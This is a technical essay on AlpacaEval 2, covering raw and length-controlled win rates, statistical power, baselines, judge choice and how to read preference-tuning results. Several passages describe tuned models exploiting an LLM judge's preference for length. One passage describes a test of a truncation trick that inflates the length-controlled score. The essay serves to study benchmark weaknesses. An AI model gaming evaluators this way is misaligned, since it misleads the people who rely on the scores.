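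Even so, 805 instructions are too few to detect small gains reliably. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would require about 6,500 instructions without pairing, or about 2,400 with pairing if verdicts changed as often as in this example. AlpacaEval's developers found that 150 instructions were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models in paired tests. But those models had win rates from about 15% to 95%, and the number of instructions needed quadruples each time the difference between two models halves.

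Researchers still publish differences well below these thresholds. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of DPO that gives each preference pair its own $\beta$. It focused on the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both models' responses had the same length. The variant's best settings were ahead of tuned DPO by 1.07 and 0.10 points on two models, and behind it by 0.61 and 1.34 points on two others. The researchers chose these settings by their LC win rates on the same 805 instructions, which favors lucky results. If nine equally good models had independent errors of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 2 points above its true level. DPO had a similar but smaller advantage, because the researchers chose its $\beta$ from three values in the same way. The results are consistent with the two methods being equally good.

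### Baseline, judge and settings

The choice of baseline can decide whether a win rate rises at all. Tsai and colleagues compared every model with both GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4 from June 2023. These are some of their raw win rates:

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untuned | 35.51% | 62.19% |
| The same model after ordinary DPO | 37.58% | 54.12% |
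| Mistral 7B after two rounds of DNO | 13.45% | 40.17% |
| Mistral 7B after three rounds of DNO | 18.53% | 37.85% |

Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset appears to help Llama slightly against GPT-4o, but Llama's win rate against the older GPT-4-0613 falls by 8 points, more than three standard errors. The third round of DNO raises Mistral's win rate against GPT-4o by 5 points and lowers it slightly, within the margin of error, against GPT-4-0613. An experimenter who had used only GPT-4-0613 as a baseline would have concluded that Mistral's training had stalled.

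Baselines that are much too strong or too weak also flatten the curve. Suppose a policy improves by 0.2 on the reward scale of the Bradley-Terry model, and its reward relative to the baseline is the same on every prompt. The gain in win rate then depends on where the policy starts:

| Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3.2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
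| 20.0% | 23.4% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 95.3% | 96.1% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The standard error also shrinks near the ends of the scale, but more slowly than the gain, so the test is most sensitive when the two models are evenly matched. This may partly explain a result in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* from late 2023. Over three epochs of DPO on Tülu 2 70B, the AlpacaEval 1 win rate rose by 5 points, then 4, then only marginally. Training may have stopped helping by the third epoch, but there may also have been little room left to improve on a benchmark where GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

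Changing the judge also changes the scores. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same responses. Mistral Large's score, apparently an LC win rate, was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged its own responses. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but most of the models had scores that were far apart, so it is weak evidence that judges would agree on which of two checkpoints of one model is better.

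Decoding settings, which control how the model generates text, are easier to overlook. AlpacaEval's predecessor, AlpacaFarm, limited responses to 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000, and its developers warn that results from the two are not comparable. Tsai and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, but about 5% of their best Llama model's responses still reached or nearly reached the limit, and some were cut off. A lower limit would have cut off more responses, and it would also have affected the score because the judge favors longer ones.

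The mix of prompts affects the win rate because a policy may improve on only some kinds of task. AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly simple, and its developers think this makes the best models look closer to weaker ones than they are. When they tested equal-sized samples from each of the five source datasets, self-instruct was the worst at distinguishing models. AlpacaEval can't detect improvements in long conversations or tool use, because every test is a single instruction with a written reply.

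### Eighty times the data, the same win rate

Tsai and colleagues also varied the minimum rating margin in DNO. The ratings run from 0 to 6, and a higher minimum leaves fewer pairs for training. All five models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the baseline was GPT-4o.

| Minimum margin | Training pairs | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 41.23% | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 42.92% | 37.72% |
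| 3 | 24,926 | 43.54% | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 40.98% | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 41.93% | 38.13% |

The largest training set has 82 times as many pairs as the smallest, yet the LC win rates differ by at most 2.4 points and the raw win rates by at most 2.6. If five equally good models had independent errors of 1.7 points, their highest and lowest raw win rates would typically differ by more than that, about 4 points. So these figures are no evidence that any margin is better than another. The differences in LC win rate look significant next to the standard error AlpacaEval prints, which is at most 0.26 points in this study, but Tsai and colleagues point out that this standard error measures only how well a regression fits, not the error from sampling instructions.

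These results don't show that the number of pairs is irrelevant, because the kind of pair changed along with the number. The average rating of the dispreferred responses fell from 3.70 at the lowest margin to 0.92 at the highest. Clearer examples may have made up for the smaller quantity, or noise may be hiding a real difference of 2 or 3 points. The team trained each model only once, and other changes to the setup had larger effects. Two runs of the full DNO method in different configurations, both with a minimum margin of 2, reached raw win rates of 48.26% and 41.77%.

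The untuned model's raw win rate was 35.51%, and all five tuned models scored at least 5 points higher. That difference is large enough to detect with 805 instructions, so the benchmark can show that preference tuning worked, but it's poorly suited to choosing between variants.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2 to compare preference-tuning methods (He et al.; Tsai et al.; Yang et al.), but the standard version is no longer easy to run. In early 2026, He and colleagues could still use the official pipeline with its default judge, gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists that model among those it shut down on March 26, 2026. The page also gives a date in October, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the model was already unavailable. The same model is the baseline, but AlpacaEval stores its responses, so they don't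 need to be generated again.

OpenAI is also retiring the obvious substitutes. It scheduled GPT-4-0613 and the later version of GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. GPT-4o, which Tsai and colleagues used as judge, and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, according to a newer OpenAI list. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access to retired models. A judge with downloadable weights would avoid the problem because researchers can keep their own copy.

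Maintenance of AlpacaEval has mostly stopped. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, dates the last leaderboard update to December 27, 2024 and calls the benchmark stale as of October 2026. It also mentions that an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge was added in August 2025, but results from that judge aren't comparable with the published leaderboard.

Klu recommends two better-maintained alternatives, Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Arena-Hard-Auto also uses an LLM judge. In Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote on responses from two anonymous models. This avoids the biases of LLM judges, but as Dubois and colleagues note, live human evaluation on this scale is too expensive for routine use during development. Older LLM-judged tests include MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10, and WildBench, which uses difficult requests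 from real users.

During a training run, a change of judge is a bigger problem than an outdated leaderboard. If GPT-4 Turbo judged the early checkpoint and another model judges the late one, the difference between the checkpoints' win rates partly reflects the change of judge. To compare the checkpoints fairly, the experimenter has to have the new judge re-evaluate the early checkpoint's saved responses.

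## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

LLM judges tend to favor longer responses, and preference tuning often makes responses longer. The win rate can therefore rise during a training run just because later checkpoints write more, even when the judge, baseline and prompts stay the same. Researchers use the length-controlled (LC) win rate to remove this effect.

AlpacaEval's developers knew about the length bias early on. According to the documentation on PyPI, the GPT-4 judge of version 1 chose the longer response 68% of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters, compared with 64% for human annotators. A rule that always picks the longer response agreed with the majority of annotators in 62.2% of cases, not much less often than a single annotator did. Because people seemed to share the bias, the developers at first didn't correct for it. They started to after AlpacaEval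 became a public leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues write that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues use the verdicts they already have to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. They can't measure this directly because the model's responses have other lengths, and asking it for new responses of a set length could also change their content.

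In causal inference, length would be called a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Replacing the early checkpoint with the late one can improve the verdict both directly, through better content, and indirectly, through longer responses, which the judge prefers. The LC win rate estimates the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the model while the mediator stays at a fixed value, here a length difference of zero.

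### The regression

The estimate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction $x$. With $z_m$ and $z_b$ again standing for the responses of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's response is

$$q = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

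where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model term works like a difference in reward: it is positive if the model generally writes better responses than the baseline, apart from length.

The length term starts from the difference in length between the two responses, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. Tanh then compresses the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and two becomes 0.96, so further lengthening soon has almost no effect. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected strongly diminishing returns from added length. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

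In the instruction term, $d_x$ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. A high value means models tend to do unusually well against the baseline on that instruction. The coefficients $\psi$ allow models to differ in how closely they follow this pattern. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. Accounting for such differences makes the other estimates more precise.

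If the model and the baseline swap roles, all three terms change sign, so the predictions before and after the swap add up to 100%. If a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the prediction is 50%. The LC win rate therefore keeps these two properties of the raw win rate.

### Fitting it in two stages

AlpacaEval's baseline never changes within a leaderboard, so $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ can be absorbed into the model's own coefficients. This leaves three numbers for each model and one for each instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, that makes 1,189 numbers to estimate from about 103,000 verdicts. The fitting and the final calculation go as follows:

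1. The developers fit one regression to all models on the leaderboard at once, with the instruction coefficient fixed at 1 for every model. From this fit they keep only the difficulties $d_x$.
2. For each model separately, the software fits $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to that model's verdicts, using the stored difficulties.
3. The software sets the length term to zero, predicts the preference on each instruction and averages the predictions.

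Fitting each model separately means that a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change other models' scores. The drawback is that the developers estimated the difficulties from the models on the leaderboard at the time. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting would improve the estimates, but didn't think the gain was worth constant changes to the leaderboard.

Each fit minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predictions move away from the judge's verdicts. To discourage the regression from fitting noise, the developers use L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, and five-fold cross-validation. They also add a weak penalty on the length coefficient. The calculation requires no new verdicts, so an experimenter who has saved the judge's output can compute LC win rates for old checkpoints.

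### Setting the length term to zero

The result of the third step is

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose an invented model has a model term of −1.0 and a length coefficient of 0.8. The instruction is of average difficulty, so the instruction term is zero, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, so the sum is −0.39 and the predicted preference is about 40%. Without the length term, the sum is −1.0 and the prediction is about 27%. The next table shows what happens if only the length changes.

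| Length difference in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted preference | After length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.61 | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 40.3% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 44.3% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 44.9% | 26.9% |

This model could raise its predicted preference from 27% to almost 45% by writing more, without improving its content. The length-controlled win rate would stay the same.

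Averaging over instructions also changes the result slightly. If $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is 1 and three instructions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, the length-controlled predictions are 11.9%, 26.9% and 50.0%. Their average is 29.6%, slightly more than the 26.9% predicted for the instruction of average difficulty. Averaging the predictions with the length term included gives a result close to the raw win rate, because the fit adjusts the model term until the average prediction roughly matches the average verdict. The difference between a model's raw and LC win rates therefore comes almost entirely from removing the length term.

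The LC figures in the table are constant because the coefficients are constant. In a real run, the software fits new coefficients for each checkpoint and has to separate the effect of length from that of quality. It can do this only if the length difference varies between instructions. If every response were several standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh would be close to 1 on every instruction, so the length term would be nearly constant and the regression couldn't distinguish it from the model term. The penalty on the length coefficient would cause the regression to attribute most of the combined effect to the model term, and part of the length effect would remain in the LC win rate.

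### Asking models to write more or less

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction on six models, including the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. They ran each model with its standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
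|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

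Adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate across a range of 41 points, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate across a range of only 10. Mixtral's LC win rate hardly changed.

The correction did less for the other models than these two cases suggest. GPT-4-0613's range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the variation relative to each model's win rate, and by this measure it fell from 25% to 10% on average. Part of that reduction occurs because the LC win rates are higher, so the same number of points is a smaller proportion of them.

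Switching from the standard to the verbose prompt is the most relevant comparison for preference tuning, which usually makes responses longer. The switch raised raw win rates by 0.3 to 14.3 points, while LC win rates changed by between -0.5 and +5.0 points. Some of the remaining gain may be real, since a more detailed response can be more useful. Still, greater length alone could account for an LC gain of two or three points between checkpoints.

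### Truncated responses

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. Someone could keep the few responses that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length and cut the rest to a few characters. The model would then lose nearly every comparison, but its losses would coincide with very short responses. A regression without a penalty would attribute those losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

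Dubois and colleagues tried this with responses from GPT-4. The raw win rate of the altered responses was 3.7%, while the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on the length coefficient and 12.2% with it. The penalty discourages a large length coefficient, so the fit attributes more of the losses to the model term. The researchers report that the penalty had no noticeable effect on models whose responses hadn't been manipulated to raise the score.

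The penalized win rate is still more than three times the raw one, so the weakness remains. But truncating responses would not have improved a model's leaderboard position, because the older versions of GPT-4 had LC win rates between 30% and 38% with their full responses, well above the truncated responses' rates even without the penalty.

### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the win rate on instructions where the model's response is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a logistic function of the average length difference.

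| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Length balancing fails when one of the two groups is small. If a model writes the longer response on 790 of 805 instructions, half of its score depends on the other 15, and the standard error of the win rate on those 15 can be as high as 13 points. Small groups also make length balancing easy to game by truncation, because a cheat can fill one group with a few excellent responses.

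Length normalization does nearly as well as the regression and resists truncation better. Its main disadvantage is that the result is no longer a true win rate, because two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

Another option is to change the baseline's responses instead of adjusting the verdicts. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Their method, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a baseline response from the same length range, so the experimenter doesn't have to predict what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been similar. But the method requires baseline responses of several lengths for every instruction, and new verdicts.

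### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues tested whether length control brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to human preferences by comparing its order of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about four places, and 0.98 means about two. The improvement is worthwhile, but neighboring models can still be in the wrong order. The improvement could also be partly luck, because the bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

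The correlation is lower among models that are closer in quality. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, calculated it for 20 of the top models on Arena in April 2024 and got 0.92. When they adjusted Arena's ranking for the style of the responses, the correlation fell to 0.88. They also found that AlpacaEval's confidence intervals didn't overlap for 83% of the pairs of models, which leaves about 32 of 190 pairs that the benchmark couldn't separate with confidence.

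*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.30 for AlpacaEval on another set of models, compared with 0.92 for its own benchmark. The percentages it gives for pairs of models suggest that it used only ten models. With so few, a few misplaced models can change the correlation a great deal, so the figure is weak evidence against AlpacaEval. But it does show that the LC win rate's correlation is not 0.98 for every set of models.

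### Using the 2024 result for models of 2026

The 0.98 correlation is good evidence that, in early 2024, the LC win rate ranked models of very different quality in roughly the right order. The correlation has been lower for newer models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and a style-adjusted Arena ranking. It found a correlation of 0.75 for the LC win rate alone and 0.93 for the LC win rate combined with IFEval, a test of instruction-following that needs no LLM judge.

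The original result also depends on a judge that OpenAI has since retired. An experimenter can fit the same regression to another judge's verdicts, as *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for personalized responses. But the stored difficulties come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, so the new judge should first evaluate the saved responses of many leaderboard models.

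Length may also affect different judges differently. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent judges on six datasets. Their accuracy generally fell with longer responses on three of the datasets, but on another it was highest at moderate lengths. These results measure the judges' accuracy, not how often they preferred the longer response, so a replacement judge needs its own test of length bias.

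The age of the baseline matters too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that agreement with human rankings is highest with a baseline of middling strength and lower with a very strong or very weak one. The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo is still a strong baseline for the small models that He and colleagues tuned in early 2026, whose LC win rates after ordinary DPO ranged from about 7% to 41%. Against the best models of late 2026, it would probably lose almost every comparison, so their win rates would be too similar to distinguish them well.

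The regression partly avoids this problem. Once the software has fitted two models against the same baseline, it can predict their LC win rate against each other from the differences between their coefficients. An experimenter can therefore switch to a different baseline without collecting new verdicts. But if both models beat GPT-4 Turbo nearly every time, the existing verdicts contain little information about which model is better.

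These leaderboard correlations were not designed to show whether the benchmark can rank checkpoints or variants from the same training setup. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* mentions that such correlations may be inadequate for comparing checkpoints from one run. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It ranked nine DPO configurations of Llama models on AlpacaEval and three other chat evaluations. At 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, AlpacaEval's ranking broadly agreed with the others, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.95. At 8 billion, AlpacaEval's correlations with the others were between −0.17 and −0.42, even though Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with both MT-Bench and an Elo rating. With nine configurations, the negative signs could easily be due to chance, but the lack of agreement is harder to dismiss,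 and it occurred at a size that researchers often use to compare preference-tuning methods.

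## What a gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates means

AlpacaEval 2 computes a raw and a length-controlled (LC) win rate from the same verdicts. The gap between them shows roughly how much a result depends on length, but its size also depends on the baseline and on how high the win rate is.

### The gap for a single model

These rows come from the March 19, 2024 leaderboard, which Dubois and colleagues reproduce in part. Responses from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters.

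| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw | LC | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 478 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

The Snorkel entry is a Mistral model tuned with DPO. It generates 16 responses to each instruction and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Its raw win rate is 19 points above GPT-4-0613's, but their LC win rates are practically equal, so the regression attributes nearly all of the lead to length.

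An LC rate above the raw rate usually means that the model writes less than the baseline. When the effect of length is small, the gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}} - \mathrm{winrate} \approx -100\,p(1-p)\,\phi\,\bar{t}$$

where $p$ is the win rate as a fraction, $\phi$ is the length coefficient and $\bar{t}$ is the average of the tanh values across instructions. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% but only about 0.04 at 4%. This explains why Falcon gains just 1.9 points although its responses are less than a quarter as long as the baseline's. In terms of odds, the correction is similar for Falcon and GPT-4-0613, multiplying them by 1.9 and 2.3.

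Changes in rank require even more careful interpretation. Guanaco 13B falls 12 places because of a half-point difference, since the weakest models have almost the same scores. Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest losses in rank were among open models tuned with RLHF, which fits the hypothesis that their developers had exploited the judge's length bias. The leaderboard can't confirm this because the models differ in many ways besides length.

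To learn what preference tuning did, one has to compare the win rates before and after it. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and take this as a sign of minimal length exploitation. Their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are an exception, with 32.1% LC and 34.8% raw. On the Mistral base model, the LC rate is slightly higher (21.5% against 20.8%) because the responses were still shorter than the baseline's, even though SimPO had doubled their mean length from 914 to 1,868 characters.

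### Four patterns

Each row below compares two models, with the starting model or the older method first. The Llama 2 row comes from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), and the others come from Meng and colleagues.

| Comparison | Raw | LC | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after SimPO | 25.3% → 40.5% | 26.0% → 44.7% | 1,920 → 1,825 characters |
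| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO and CPO | 24.9% → 28.8% | 26.8% → 23.8% | 1,808 → 3,245 characters |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, before and after DPO | 14.7% → 12.6% | 13.9% → 23.3% | 296 → 218 words |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after SLiC-HF | 25.3% → 27.5% | 26.0% → 26.9% | 1,920 → 1,977 characters |

When both rates rise, as with SimPO on Llama, greater length is not a plausible explanation, especially if the responses became shorter. The judge evidently prefers the responses for some other reason. But the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 68.7% to 50.7%, so a rise in both rates doesn't show that a model improved at everything.

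If both win rates rise but the raw rate rises more, length accounts for part of the raw gain. SimPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate by 20.1 points and its length-controlled rate by 15.0, so about a quarter of the raw gain disappears under length control.

Both rates can also rise because of judge preferences unrelated to length. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) reports gains in both when an LLM judge picked the best of several responses, and concludes that the chosen responses are high quality regardless of length. But another LLM judge graded those responses, so a preference shared by both judges, such as one for tidy formatting, could also have raised both rates.

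A rise in only the raw rate suggests that the judge is rewarding length, but it doesn't show whether users would find the longer responses more useful. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the tuning methods raised a small model's raw win rate, but many lowered its LC rate. The best method reached about 36% raw and 17% LC. These figures come from the older AlpacaEval 1, which uses a weaker baseline, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

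When researchers tuned Llama 2 70B Chat with DPO on 3,200 human-written preference pairs, its LC win rate rose while its raw win rate fell by 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Its responses also became about a quarter shorter. The model therefore did roughly as well against GPT-4 Turbo with fewer words, which is a gain if users value brevity. The LC rate of 23.3% is still a prediction about longer responses that the model didn't write. One could test it by asking the model for more detail and measuring the raw win rate again.

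When both rates stay flat, there may still be a change that the benchmark didn't detect. SLiC-HF, an older tuning method based on likelihood rankings, raised Llama's raw win rate by 2.2 points and its LC rate by 0.9. The raw gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, about 1.8 points. But on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult technical prompts, the win rate rose from 22.3% to 26.2%, and the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Mean response length fell slightly on that benchmark, so the gain wasn't due to longer responses.

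### Why CPO and DPO change places

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) resembles DPO without the reference model. It uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward and adds a loss for imitating the preferred response. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, its raw win rate is 3.9 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate is 3.0 points lower.

CPO's responses average about 1,200 characters longer than the baseline's, and DPO's about 240 shorter. Setting the length term to zero removes CPO's length advantage, which lowers its win rate by 5.0 points, and DPO's small disadvantage, which raises its win rate by 1.9 points. Together these changes move DPO ahead of CPO.

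Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 points for each raw win rate. If the LC rates are about as uncertain, their difference of 3.0 points could be due to chance. The reversal is more reliable than that difference, because the raw and LC rates come from the same verdicts and much of the sampling error cancels. So these results show that CPO's raw lead depends on length, but not that DPO writes better responses.

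CPO also had the highest win rate of any method on Arena-Hard for this model, and Meng and colleagues suspected that its longer responses had helped. Arena-Hard-v2 now includes an optional length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applies it to a new method for controlling length in reinforcement learning. The correction lowered the method's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30, using the same responses and verdicts. The method still beat two competing methods, one of them by only 0.37 points.

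### Models that write only long responses

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model gives both long and short responses. The regression needs both to separate length from quality, a condition that statisticians call positivity.

Their example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on responses written by GPT-4 Turbo. Its LC win rate rose by 7.0 points, while its responses grew by an average of 1,883 characters. The untuned model averages about 1,900 characters in Meng and colleagues' tests, so the tuned one probably wrote almost twice as much as the baseline. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, the average gain over training was only 0.5 points on one version and 2.7 on another. A different training method raised the score on the first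 version by an average of 2.9 points, but raised the LC win rate by only 5.1.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say only that positivity may have failed here. Even when the mean length is high, many responses may be close to the baseline's length, and the regression can then still work. Extreme length also doesn't always produce a high LC rate. Fine-tuning on another dataset added 12,669 characters and lowered the LC rate by 22.3 points. The mismatch with MixEval-Hard isn't decisive, since a model can get better at open-ended writing without answering more factual questions correctly.

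The high LC rate may also reflect bias in the judge. The fine-tuned model had learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge, and judges often favor responses from their own model family. Length control would not remove that preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the bias of several judges toward their own responses and those of related models, and adding a term for length left the estimates almost unchanged.

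The objection therefore justifies checking the data, but not discarding every LC win rate. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer responses when positivity fails. These responses add the missing evidence, although the prompts may also change their content.

### Asking for a different length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows that a word limit in the prompt can change the length-controlled (LC) win rate substantially. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to obey word limits, its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. At the best limit, it did about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger model at the time. A developer could therefore raise the LC win rate by choosing a favorable limit, without further training.

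Some of that variation may be legitimate. A model limited to a few words must leave things out, and even a perfect length correction shouldn't give it credit for content it never wrote. Some may also be noise. If ten equally good settings had independent errors of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest would typically differ by 4 or 5 points. The errors here are probably smaller and correlated, because every setting uses the same instructions. In either case, a difference of a few LC points between models whose answers differ in length is weak evidence of better training.

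An alternative is to put a word limit in the instruction. One test did this for 802 AlpacaEval prompts, setting the limit to the length of the shortest response from three strong models and using that response as the baseline. Any response over the limit loses automatically. A version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it 10% of the time and won 39%. A model can't win this test by writing more than the baseline, but the test also measures how well a model keeps to a word limit, so one that writes excellent responses and counts words badly gets a low score.

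### When extra length is useful

A longer response may contain an extra example or a warning that the reader needs. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects preferences mainly because longer responses contain more information. If so, removing the effect of length also removes some of the value of that information.

GPT-4 was prompted for concise responses, detailed responses, and responses that were detailed, relevant and logical. People and an LLM judge compared each kind with GPT-4's default responses. A second comparison used AdapAlpaca, which matches the length of the baseline response to that of the response being tested.

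| Prompt | People, default baseline | Raw | LC | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate matches human preferences poorly, since it differs from the first column by 7 to 24 points. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because people were reacting to the actual lengths, whereas the LC rate is supposed to exclude the effect of length. The matched comparison is closer to what the LC rate estimates, and the LC rate differs from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

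The largest of these supports the objection. The LC rate implies that the detailed, relevant and logical responses would be no better than GPT-4's default responses at equal length, but people preferred them in 59% of length-matched comparisons. The regression may have attributed some of their quality to length. However, AdapAlpaca's win rates may be inflated, because GPT-4 had to write the matched baseline responses to a prescribed length, and padding or cutting may have made them worse.

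Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to evaluate Tülu 2 before and after DPO:

| Model size | Raw gain from DPO | Gain with matched lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13B | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70B | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

DPO made the responses of all three models longer, but between two thirds and five sixths of the win-rate gain remained after length matching. The gain shrank by only about 1.5 points in each case, so no single row is strong evidence of length bias, but it shrank for all three models.

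Whether to control for length depends on the purpose. Lambert, in a chapter of his book on Manning's website, argues that style is closely tied to information and has value of its own. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may reasonably care more about the raw win rate, ideally with people as judges. A researcher who wants to know whether a tuning method did more than lengthen responses also needs the LC rate.

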